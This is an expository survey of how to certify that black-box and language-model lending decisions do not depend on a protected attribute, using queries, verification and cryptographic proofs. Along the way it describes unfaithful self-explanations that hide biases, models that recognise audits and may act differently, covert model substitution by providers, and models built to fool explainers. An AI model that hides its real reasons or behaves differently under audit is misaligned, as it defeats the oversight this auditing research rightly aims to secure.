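A lender might also want to show that trivial changes to an application, such as £10 more income, don't alter decisions. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, studied when an outsider can estimate how often a model either makes a mistake or would change its answer after a small change to the input. They call this certification, although it estimates a share and so gives a statistical bound. The outsider has a random sample of inputs, can query the model, and knows what class of models it belongs to.

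Suppose the model is linear and uses two numerical features, so its decision boundary is a straight line. If "small changes" means moves whose total size across the two features is at most 1, the possible applications form a diamond around the real one. Any line that divides the diamond separates at least one corner from the centre. The auditor can therefore query the centre and the four corners, and if all five answers agree, the decision is the same throughout the diamond. Checking 738 applicants this way takes 3,690 queries and estimates the share whose decision is unaffected by small changes to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

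If a small change instead means a move of straight-line distance up to 1, the applications form a disc, and no finite number of queries is enough, because a line can always cut off a sliver of the disc between two of the edge points the auditor has tried.

Ashtiani and colleagues get round this by accepting a less exact answer. The auditor must count applicants whose decision changes within a distance of 1 and leave out those whose decision stays the same up to $1+\gamma$, but may do either with those in between. The auditor then only needs to query the corners of a polygon that contains the disc of radius 1 and fits inside the disc of radius $1+\gamma$. A tolerance $\gamma$ of 10% requires eight corners, 1% requires 23, and 0.01% requires 223.

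This tolerance doesn't help with every class of models. One exception is the class of models that approve exactly one point and reject everything else. By the usual statistical measure of complexity, no nontrivial class is simpler, and a learner needs few examples to do well on it. But the auditor can't certify its members, because the approved point could be anywhere the auditor hasn't queried.

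Whether a guarantee can be computed from queries depends on whether each input has a finite *witness set*, a set of points at which the model's outputs determine, for every model in the class, whether a small change to the input would alter the decision. The centre and corners of the diamond form such a set. For the lender's rule, the only relevant change is flipping the protected attribute, so the application and its twin form a witness set for every deterministic model. An auditor can therefore bound how often the rule fails without knowing the model's class.

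### Certifying a different model

*Randomized smoothing* obtains guarantees by replacing the model with a new one. For each input, the new model queries the original on many randomly altered copies and outputs the average. This average changes more gradually than the original output, and the amount of randomness determines how fast it can change.

One version, which Jin and colleagues analyse, makes copies of the input and randomly hides features in each, keeping every feature with probability $\lambda$. Adding one feature to the input affects only a fraction $\lambda$ of the copies, so the average score of any answer changes by at most $\lambda$. Adding $r$ features can therefore lower the leading answer's score by at most $r\lambda$ and raise another answer's by at most $r\lambda$. The leading answer keeps the highest score if its original lead is more than $2r\lambda$. Since no lead can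 exceed 1, this method can't certify anything beyond $r = 1/(2\lambda)$, which is two features when $\lambda = 0.25$.

The argument works for any original model, but it certifies only the smoothed version, as both Jin and colleagues and Dhurandhar and colleagues point out. Stronger smoothing gives stronger guarantees but usually reduces accuracy, because it also blurs differences the model needs to detect. Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing often made explanations more stable with little loss of accuracy, but it was too weak to give useful certificates of this kind.

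A lender could use a similar idea to obey its rule perfectly. It would run its model twice on every application, once with each value of the protected attribute, and use the average:

$$\tilde f(x) = \tfrac12 f(x) + \tfrac12 f(x^{\text{flip}}) .$$

Flipping the attribute swaps the two terms and leaves the average unchanged, so $\tilde f$ obeys the rule for every application, whatever $f$ is. Nobody has to look inside $f$ to certify this. But the certificate is useless if the lender keeps using $f$ to make decisions, so somebody has to check that it uses $\tilde f$ instead. The lender also has to decide what to do when the average is ½, which happens exactly when $f$ breaks the rule.

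### One truthful counterfactual

When the auditor knows the model's class, an honest provider's explanations can replace many queries. In XAudit, Yadav proves that one query is enough to audit a linear classifier with numerical features if the provider returns the closest counterfactual along with the decision, because the counterfactual changes each feature in proportion to its weight. Learning a linear classifier with $d$ features from decisions alone takes on the order of $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error.

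This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because an audit of one feature doesn't require learning the whole classifier. Suppose the auditor has an approved and a rejected application from the same group. Twenty queries, each at the midpoint of the remaining interval between them, locate the decision boundary to within a millionth of the original distance. The auditor then flips the protected attribute at a point on each side of the boundary. One of the two decisions will change unless the attribute's weight is zero or extremely small. This takes about 22 queries regardless of the number of features, although only the exact counterfactual can prove that the weight is zero.

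Other kinds of explanation help less reliably. A truthful anchor saves no queries if it covers only inputs whose decisions the auditor could already work out. More typical anchors did help in XAudit's experiments. On census data, they cut the number of queries the auditor needed to learn a linear model to a given accuracy by more than half.

For decision trees, the explanation is the path an input follows through the tree. The auditor changes one answer on the path at a time to explore new branches, and stops when the protected feature appears. The table shows results for the deepest trees, averaged over 1,000 runs. The protected feature was sex in the census and credit data, and the type of wilderness area in the forest data.

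| Dataset | Nodes in the tree | Queries with explanations | Queries with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

Every tree in the experiments used the feature, so these figures show how quickly an auditor can find it. To prove that a tree never uses a feature, the auditor must explore every branch, which takes a number of queries proportional to the number of nodes. Finding the feature on a path doesn't by itself prove a violation, since both branches below it might lead to the same decision. The auditor should confirm the violation by changing the feature and querying again.

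All these savings depend on truthful explanations. Suppose a lender's linear model gives income a weight of 4 and age a weight of 3, although the lender must not use age. An applicant is 25 points short of approval. The closest counterfactual raises income by 4 units and age by 3, a distance of 5. The lender instead reports that raising income by 6.25 units, with no change in age, would be enough. A query confirms that this application would be approved, so the model seems not to use age.

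Yadav suggests looking for a closer approval by sampling random points from the ball centered on the applicant that reaches as far as the reported counterfactual. With two features, about 5% of the points would expose the lie. If the form had 18 more features that the model didn't use, only about one in 430,000 would. Changing the applicant's age at the reported counterfactual would take far fewer queries. That application is on the decision boundary, so even a slightly lower age turns the approval into a rejection.

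Checking explanations can also take more samples than testing the model directly. By XAudit's formula, an auditor needs about 18,400 samples to verify an anchor's stated accuracy to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence. Without explanations, the auditor needs about 300 random pairs to detect, with the same confidence, a violation that affects 1% of pairs.

None of these checks works if the provider answers every query with a model other than the one it actually uses, because the decisions and explanations would still be consistent with each other. Yadav proposes that the provider give the real model to a trusted third party, who would answer the auditor's queries instead.

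## Does the answer change for language models behind an interface?

Suppose the lender now sends each application as text to another company's large language model, through an interface that returns a decision with reasons. The two-model argument still applies, because a second system could give the same answers to every prompt the auditor tried and still break the lender's rule on a prompt the auditor didn't try. Certification and proving a violation both become harder.

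### The same application, a different decision

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing at random among the likely candidates. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026) tested whether models endorse drugs that a patient's mutation makes ineffective. Four models judged 730 cases three times each at temperature 1. All three answers agreed in 75.6% to 88.8% of cases, depending on the model. The overall endorsement rates varied less, by at most 4.8 percentage points.

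Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers, as *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) notes. The setting has no effect on some models, including DeepSeek's reasoning model, according to company documentation quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026).

The two-query check assumed determinism. Without it, the lender's rule has to be about probabilities. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the model approves application $x$, the rule becomes

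$$p(x) = p(x^{\text{flip}}) \quad \text{for all } x \in X .$$

If a language model's answers are random, one pair of different decisions no longer proves a violation. A model that approves an applicant 60% of the time, whatever the applicant's group, will give the two versions of the application different decisions 48% of the time. If the real approval probabilities are 50% and 55%, an auditor needs about 1,560 queries for each version of one application to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. No number of queries can prove that two probabilities are exactly equal, so an auditor couldn't certify even the toy hiring model with 60 possible applicants if its answers were random.

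### Which system is answering?

The check also assumed a fixed function, but a company that runs a language model can replace it between queries. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that the company might do so covertly, or mix the answers of two models at random. Honest updates also violate the assumption. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared attributions from runs about two months apart, and the differences partly reflected changes in the models on offer.

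Auditors can detect many model substitutions. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) needed only a few hundred requests to detect a provider that answered 10% of them with a different model, and its test stayed within its false-alarm limit for all 26 honest services. *KBF* (2026) reports detecting all 155 substitutions it tried across 16 services. But these tests only establish whether a service matches a reference version of the model. That version might itself break the lender's rule, and a statistical bound measured on last month's version doesn't apply to this month's.

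The interface may also add a *system prompt* (instructions that the user doesn't see) and filters that block some answers. The auditor then observes $f(s, x)$, where $s$ stands for everything the interface adds, and $s$ can change without any change to the model. Even one line of the system prompt can greatly change the answer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) investigates a case in which a model invented a file name because a line in its system prompt required "NO other text". Without that line, the model pointed out that the file was missing. An auditor who tests a model through its public interface may therefore learn little about how it behaves under the lender's own instructions.

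### No column to flip

With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about $10^{94}$ possible messages of 20 words, too many to test them all. A random sample can still give a statistical bound, but only if the auditor knows which distribution to sample from. A lender can draw on its own past applications, but nobody has a settled distribution of prompts for a general-purpose model, since people keep finding new uses for it.

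Free text also has no field for the protected attribute. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, changed an applicant's apparent sex by, for example, swapping pronouns, turning "Neil" into "Neila", or adding the word "male" to a job title. The same model could react to one edit but not another. Some edits also changed more than intended, and a quality check removed 42% of the factors the researchers had planned to test. In text, $x^{\text{flip}}$ is a family of edits, and an auditor has to argue that each one changes only the attribute.

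### Scoring words by hiding them

LIME and SHAP work on text by hiding some of the words and querying the model again. Computing exact Shapley values for a 20-word prompt requires a query for every subset of the words, which is $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 queries. At one query a second, this takes about 12 days.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, get by with far fewer queries:

1. **Mask and query.** Keep a random subset $S$ of the words, replace the rest with a placeholder, and record a number $f(S)$. For a classifier, this is the score of the original answer. For free text, it measures how likely the model is to produce its original reply from the masked prompt.
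2. **Fit.** Train a series of small decision trees to predict $f(S)$ from $S$, with each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones.
3. **Extract.** Rewrite the trees as a sum of interactions between words and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in two of their tests.
4. **Refine.** Re-estimate the remaining terms by regression if this improves the fit.

The result is a surrogate of the form

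$$\hat f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T),$$

where $F(T)$ is the strength of the interaction among the words in $T$. Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times $n \log_2 n$ queries for $n$ features. For 20 words, this comes to between 173 and 692, or less than 12 minutes at one query a second.

The saving depends on a few interactions explaining most of the model's behaviour. Suppose the model reverses its decision for only one of the 1,048,576 subsets, the same kind of hidden exception that made the other black-box methods fail. This formula spreads the exception over all 1,048,576 terms, each smaller than a millionth, and the method will almost certainly discard them.

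Interactions do matter for ordinary accuracy. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words one at a time give "never" and "fails" positive scores of their own, whereas Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, the predecessor of ProxySPEX, identified the double negative. They also show how to recover the Shapley score of word $i$ from the interactions:

$$\phi_i = -2 \sum_{T \ni i,\; |T| \text{ odd}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|} .$$

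Terms with an even number of words do not contribute to the scores. For example, if a model approves only when exactly one of two phrases is present, both phrases score zero.

Kang and colleagues measured how well each method's scores predict the model's output on 10,000 random maskings of each text. The table gives $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average output, and negative for worse ones.

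| Task and length | SHAP | LIME | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 16–31 words | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | −6.77 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Questions about a paragraph, 32–63 words | −0.07 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Questions about several articles, 32–63 sentences | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

SHAP predicted outputs for masked text very poorly, but its scores are designed to add up to the output for the full text. The models were small by current standards. Even SPEX left around 40% of the variation unexplained on the two question-answering tasks, and all these figures concern masked text, which is unlike the text most models were trained on.

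### Random answers and Shapley scores

Many interfaces return only text, with no scores or probabilities. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) handle this by measuring how similar each new answer is to the original one. They prove that with random answers, Shapley scores need not add up to the model's output, because the same subset of features can get a different answer each time it is queried. Saving the first answer for each subset and reusing it makes the scores add up again. It also reduces the number of calls for 20 features from about 21 million to 1,048,576. Naudot and colleagues warn that reusing answers can make the model look less random than it is.

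Reusing answers doesn't rescue the most useful inference from SHAP, that a non-zero score for race proves the model uses race. Suppose a model ignores the application and approves or rejects by tossing a fair coin. With two features, race and income, there are four subsets, and each gets its own toss. The score for race is

$$\phi_{\text{race}} = \tfrac12\bigl[h(\text{race}) - h(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[h(\text{race, income}) - h(\text{income})\bigr],$$

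where $h$ is the saved result for each subset. This is zero only if the two positive terms contain as many approvals as the two negative ones, which happens with probability 3/8. The model ignores race, yet race gets a non-zero score 62.5% of the time. Averaging many answers per subset shrinks these false scores but doesn't remove them.

### When the model gives its own reasons

A language model can also explain its decisions in words, either by reasoning step by step before it answers (a *chain of thought*) or by giving reasons afterwards. These explanations are also outputs of the model, and nothing forces them to match the process that produced the decision.

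*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the usual test. The tester adds one factor to a prompt and checks whether the decision changes. The explanation is faithful if it mentions the factor if and only if the decision changes. Since answers vary randomly, the tester should repeat each version. Karvonen and colleagues ran each version 30 times on Gemma 3 27B, which misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 responses. After they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one response out of 30.

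Many studies use planted hints as the added factor. Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models and found acknowledgment rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

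These rates depend heavily on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates also depend on which text the auditor can read. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did, so an applicant who receives only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

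### Unmentioned reasons for a loan decision

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the test closest to the lender's problem. Seven models decided 2,500 synthetic loan applications, each in two versions that differed in one factor. Randomness in the models' answers gives some pairs different decisions, but it should favour each version equally often, so the researchers tested whether the differences went mostly in one direction. They counted a factor as unmentioned if the model cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs with different decisions.

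Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from majority religions, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as decisive against one version of the applicant but outweighed by good credit for the other. Five of the seven models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 points, and they usually didn't mention sex.

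This is strong evidence that an explanation that looks unbiased can't establish that a model isn't using a protected attribute. Changing the attribute and querying again exposed the bias, but this method can also miss biases. It found 34 of the 40 secret biases that the researchers planted in the system prompt of Gemma 3 27B. It tests only the factors that another language model proposes, and it would miss an attribute that helps some applicants and hurts equally many others.

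### Do self-explanations help at all?

They do help people predict a model's behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked five predictor models to guess how another model would answer a slightly different question, with and without its explanation of the first answer. They report the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}} .$$

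If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is a third, because 10 of the 30 points missing from a perfect score have been recovered. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain was between 11% and 37%.

Most of this gain doesn't depend on the model having special information about itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, for example), the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar result for three small open models. Reading Llama 3's chain of thought improved predictions of its answers to other questions by 24 points, but it also improved predictions of the other models' answers by an average of 18. In the same experiment, explanations given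 after the answer added 3 to 4 points, the sentence that a perturbation method scored highest added 10 to 17, and the highest-scoring word added almost nothing.

Some explanations are misleading. After reading them, all five of Mayne and colleagues' predictors were wrong in 7.7% of cases for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.1% for the small Qwen 3 0.6B. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve. Its explanation did not reveal that the choice depended on sex, the kind of dependence that the lender's rule forbids. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is an average and may not be enough where safety requires a worst-case guarantee.

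A self-explanation is more useful to an auditor if it makes a claim they can check by querying the model. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own decision would change, and larger models succeeded more often. An auditor can use such an edit as a lead, but still has to test it on the model, preferably many times.

### From the audit to real use

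*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 post by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that recent models often consider the possibility that they are being tested. If this affects their decisions, an audit's results may not apply to real use.

A statistical bound then weakens in a simple way. Leave randomness aside, and suppose the model breaks the lender's rule for a share $p$ of real applications. It treats a share $t$ of the audit's applications as real and obeys the rule on the rest. The audit will find violations at a rate of only $tp$. A clean sample of 3,000 pairs shows, with 95% confidence, that $tp$ is below 0.1%, so

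$$p \le \frac{0.1\%}{t} .$$

If $t$ is 10%, the bound on real violations is 1% instead of 0.1%. Sending copies of real applications through the lender's normal channel should bring $t$ closer to 1, but an auditor who sees only the answers to audit prompts cannot measure $t$.

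## What has to be added to queries to obtain a certificate?

An auditor who only queries the model cannot rule out that the lender's rule fails on an untried application, or that the model answers the auditor differently from how it answers real applicants. More queries of the same kind remove neither doubt, but specialists disagree about whether auditors should worry about this.

### Must an auditor look inside?

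Casper and colleagues argue that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. An auditor can use queries to show that a failure exists by triggering it. An auditor who understands the model's internal computations can also gather evidence that a failure doesn't exist. Code, training data and internal test results help the auditor decide where to look.

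Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for a living, disagreed in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She collects all the historical data she can get, rather than inventing inputs, and checks how the system treated actual people. In her view, an auditor has to decide whether something is going wrong, not find out where, and an auditor who was also paid to fix the faults would have a conflict of interest. She agrees that black-box explanations are unreliable, but concludes that auditors should test for harm instead of asking for explanations.

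For many purposes she is right. If the lender has complete records of last year's 200,000 decisions, an auditor can calculate the gap in approval rates without sampling error or artificial applicants. This calculation would expose a lender that never reads the race field but rejects whole postcodes, a practice the lender's rule permits.

The same records provide little information about rare cases. If half the applicants came from each group and the lender rejected 40 people in group B because of their group, group B's approval rate would fall by 0.04 percentage points, which nobody would notice. The records also contain only one version of each application, so they don't show what the lender would have decided with the protected attribute flipped. They also cover only last year's applicants. O'Neil asks for a system that *consistently* passes a battery of tests, which means repeating them,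 but each repetition again covers only people the lender has already dealt with.

Casper and colleagues' case has a gap too, because access to a model's weights lets someone try to prove a property but doesn't guarantee a proof. They admit that thorough analysis of large models remains an open challenge. They also count gradient-based explanations among the benefits of white-box access, but a certificate requires a different use of the weights. Integrated Gradients, which needs white-box access, did no better than SHAP in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments.

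If every weight attached to the race input is zero, race can't affect the output, and an auditor who can read the weights can confirm this in seconds. Source code can be enough even for a huge model. If the lender's program deletes the race field before calling the model, and nothing else passes that field along, the rule holds for every application. The auditor still has to establish that the lender runs this program. Free text is harder, since nobody can delete an applicant's race from a letter with the same confidence.

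### Proving a property from the weights

When the model does read the protected attribute, a *verifier* can try to prove that it never changes a decision. Here is a network small enough to check by hand. Let $x$ be income in units of £100,000, between 0 and 1, and let $g$ be 1 for group A and 0 for group B. The network computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 2x - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x + 0.2g - 0.5), \qquad s = h_1 + h_2,$$

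and the lender approves if $s$ is above 0.5. The verifier takes a whole range of incomes at once, allows either group, and works out the lowest and highest value each quantity could have.

| Income | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $s$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 to £60,000 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.5 | Always rejected, so the rule holds |
| £60,000 to £80,000 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 1.1 | Undecided |
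| £80,000 to £100,000 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.9 to 1.7 | Always approved, so the rule holds |

The first and last rows cover infinitely many incomes, which no list of queries could do. The verifier splits the middle range in two. Between £70,000 and £80,000, $s$ is at least 0.6, so the rule holds there too. Between £60,000 and £70,000, the bounds are still inconclusive, so the verifier tests an applicant on £65,000. This applicant scores 0.65 in group A and 0.45 in group B, which refutes the rule.

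This is *interval bound propagation*, one of the simplest techniques that *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) describes. Better techniques track how the quantities vary together, which gives tighter bounds and so requires fewer splits. But the number of splits can still grow exponentially with the size of the network, so verifiers have a time limit, after which they report the result as unknown.

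*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams whose tools competed on 25 sets of problems using hardware of equal cost. Such methods do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models, as *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) acknowledges. That paper has much more success with *additive* networks, which compute a separate function of each feature and add up the results, because the verifier can handle one small function at a time. A lender that expects to need a certificate could choose this kind of model from the start. An auditor who had confirmed the additive structure would need only one pair of queries to certify the lender's rule.

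### Explanations that come with a proof

A verifier can also produce an explanation. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) deals with *robust explanations*, which are sufficient feature sets with a limit on how far the remaining features may move. For a given input and radius $\epsilon$, the verifier proves that all the features outside the explanation can move by up to $\epsilon$ at the same time without changing the decision.

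The basic method goes through the features in order. In an example with a small network trained on breast cancer data, the verifier proved that features 1 to 5 could all move by up to 0.6 without changing the prediction. Moving feature 6 as well could change it, so feature 6 went into the explanation. The verifier proved that feature 8 could also move safely, but it ran out of time on features 7 and 9. The explanation was therefore features 6, 7 and 9, although 7 and 9 might not matter.

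De Palma and colleagues address this by reporting three outcomes separately: features that the verifier has shown can vary without changing the decision, features for which it has found a change of decision, and features for which it could establish neither. With this definition and a faster algorithm, they obtain useful explanations for networks with hundreds of thousands of nonlinear units. The strictest kind of robust explanation, which contains no unnecessary features, has been hard to compute except for networks with tens of units or very few inputs.

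In the lender's case, if the protected attribute is among the cleared features, the verifier has proved the rule for this applicant and for everyone who differs from the applicant only by small changes in those features. But the radius must be large enough to reach the attribute's other value. If the groups are coded as 0 and 1, a radius of 0.25, which De Palma and colleagues use in one of their image examples, would not cover a switch from one group to the other.

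Some researchers reduce the computation needed for a formal explanation by computing it on a simpler surrogate. *FAME* (2026) notes that the resulting guarantee need not hold for the original model. To apply a proof about the surrogate to the original, the auditor must still establish where the two models agree, which again means certifying a property of a model known only through its inputs and outputs.

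Verification can also remove the sampling error from SHAP. To compute a score exactly, the standard software goes through every subset of the features. Boetius and colleagues' algorithm, VeriSHAP, divides the subsets into batches, uses a verifier to bound the feature's contribution over each whole batch at once, and then splits the batches with the loosest bounds. At every stage it has proven lower and upper bounds on the score, and these bounds eventually meet.

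On the German Credit data, VeriSHAP typically took 20 seconds to compute exact scores, while the standard software took nine. On credit card default data, the standard software ran out of memory and VeriSHAP took 133 seconds. VeriSHAP can handle more features if the user accepts some imprecision. On a sonar dataset with $2^{60}$ subsets, it bounded the scores to within 10% of the model's output in 13 seconds, but couldn't find the exact scores within the ten-minute limit. On three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, it couldn't produce tight bounds.

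VeriSHAP uses background data, so if it proves that the SHAP value for race lies between, say, 0.02 and 0.05, the model uses race. Bounds of exactly zero don't certify that the model follows the lender's rule, because effects can cancel. Anyone with the weights and a verifier would do better to check the rule directly with the verifier.

### Proofs about a model nobody else can see

All of this requires the weights, which lenders want to keep secret. Lenders can use two cryptographic tools to prove facts about the weights without revealing them.

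The first is a *commitment*, a short string that the lender computes from its weights and publishes. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the lender can't later find different weights that match it. The second is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the lender convince an applicant that a statement about the committed weights is true without revealing anything else. If the statement is false, the lender has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

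Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, use both tools to give each applicant a personal certificate. It consists of a number $\epsilon$ such that

$$\lVert x_{\setminus S} - x^*_{\setminus S} \rVert_2 \le \epsilon \;\implies\; f(x) = f(x^*),$$

where $x^*$ is the application and $x_{\setminus S}$ means the application $x$ without its protected attributes. Everyone within distance $\epsilon$ of the applicant in the permitted features gets the same decision, whatever their group.

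To find $\epsilon$, the lender sets the protected attribute to each of its values and measures how far the applicant is from the nearest decision boundary. The smallest of these distances is the certificate. In the toy network above, the boundary is at £60,000 for group A and about £66,700 for group B, so an applicant on £50,000 gets a certificate of £10,000. Proving exact distances takes a lot of computation, so FairProof uses a lower bound that requires only simple arithmetic.

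The algorithm printed in the paper appears to leave out a necessary step. It measures the applicant's distance to the decision boundary in each group but doesn't check that the decision is the same in every group. For example, the applicant on £65,000 is approved in group A and rejected in group B. The distances are £5,000 and about £1,700, so the algorithm would report a certificate of about £1,700 when the correct value is zero. A lender that decided by group alone would get an even larger certificate, because with the group fixed there is no boundary to find. An easy fix is for the lender to also prove that the decision at $x^*$ is the same for every value of the protected attribute.

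On the German Credit dataset, FairProof took an average of 1.17 minutes to generate a certificate on an ordinary processor, and the proof was 43.5 kilobytes. Checking a proof takes seconds. The networks had only 6 to 10 hidden units, and the preparatory work grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. The researchers accept that the method may not be practical for very large models. Each certificate also covers only the neighbourhood of one applicant, so even many certificates together don't certify the model for everyone.

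### An honest computation of a poor explanation

The same approach can prove that a lender computed an explanation honestly. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) does this for LIME. The lender commits to its model and either commits to LIME's settings or publishes them. Every applicant then receives a decision, an explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model.

Some of LIME's steps needed redesigning to make the proof affordable:

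- **Sampling.** The lender and the applicant each contribute a secret or random number, and the sum determines LIME's artificial applications. Neither side can steer the sample towards a convenient result.
- **Weighting.** Proof systems handle exponentials badly, so the proof looks up the weights in a table.
- **Fitting.** The proof doesn't repeat the search for the best linear model. It shows that the reported model's error is within a small margin of the lowest possible, which is much easier to check.

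With 300 artificial applications per explanation, generating a proof took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took at most 0.12 seconds. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the server had 64 processors. A variant that first finds the nearest point with a different decision and explains the model there took almost five minutes.

ExpProof prevents a lender from explaining one model and using another, or from rerunning LIME until it gets the result it wants, but it doesn't make the explanation informative. At one neighbourhood width, LIME can give the group a coefficient of about zero even when changing the group reverses every decision. If a lender had committed to that width, ExpProof would produce a valid proof of that coefficient. ExpProof also can't help when someone has built the model itself to mislead explainers, as Slack and colleagues did, a limitation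 the paper acknowledges.

They suggest that a proof of *training* would deal with such models. That technology has advanced quickly. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested proofs of training on language models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, and the proving time for a 512-token challenge rose from 15.7 seconds for the smallest to 130.6 seconds for the largest. But a lender can follow a training procedure exactly and still end up with a model that breaks the rule, so a proof of training doesn't certify that the model follows the rule either.

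### A bound that stays attached to the model

Proofs can also show that a committed model produced a particular output. This used to be slow for language models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B and found that one proof took 388 seconds to generate and 2.36 seconds to check. The paper's own protocol reveals some of the model's weights and the activity of neurons along a path through the network. Committing to a run took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12, but the proof was about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

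Full proofs have also become much faster. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by proving time per parameter per token. Sable took between 0.48 and 0.75 picoseconds on a model with 32 billion parameters, while zkLLM took 30.2 on a smaller model, though part of the difference comes from newer hardware. Sable doesn't yet keep the weights secret. FlashProve, another system in the comparison, keeps them secret and took 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter per token.

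By these figures, a useful kind of audit is practical. The lender commits to its model. The auditor then draws 3,000 real applications at random and requests a decision, with proof, on each one and on a copy with the protected attribute flipped. At FlashProve's speed, a 1,000-token application would take about 18 seconds for a model with 32 billion active parameters, so all 6,000 would take about 30 hours. If the lender has fixed the model's random choices in advance and no decision changes, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that flipping the attribute changes the decision for less than 0.1% of such applications. If real applicants also receive proofs, the lender can't secretly switch to another model, so the bound applies to the model that makes the decisions.

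The auditor must draw the test sample after the lender has committed to a model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a cryptographic certificate can fail in use if the provider already knew the test data, and that test data independent of the model restores the guarantee. The result is still a statistical bound, but outsiders can trust it without seeing the model.

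### Hiding the audit's questions

Many providers won't be able or willing to attach a proof to every decision. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, propose a cheaper protection against answers altered for the auditor. Their protocol leaves the model as it is and hides which questions the auditor is asking:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate applications.
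2. The provider records the model's decision on every one and commits to the whole list.
3. The auditor picks a smaller audit set at random and retrieves only those decisions, without the provider learning which ones they are.
4. The auditor calculates the gap in approval rates and decides whether the provider passes.

Step 3 uses *private information retrieval*. Suppose the list contains four decisions, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor sends the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0 in encrypted form. The provider multiplies each decision by the matching number and adds up the results, which gives 1. The encryption lets the provider do this arithmetic without decrypting anything, so it sees neither the request nor the result. The provider uses every decision on the list in the sum, so its work doesn't reveal which one the auditor requested.

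Retrieval takes little time or data. One retrieval from a list of 128 kibibytes, enough for about a million yes/no decisions, took about a millisecond and used 8 kibibytes of data. From a list of 8 gibibytes, it took 3.6 seconds. The main burden is running the model, which the provider has to do on many more applications than the auditor will look at.

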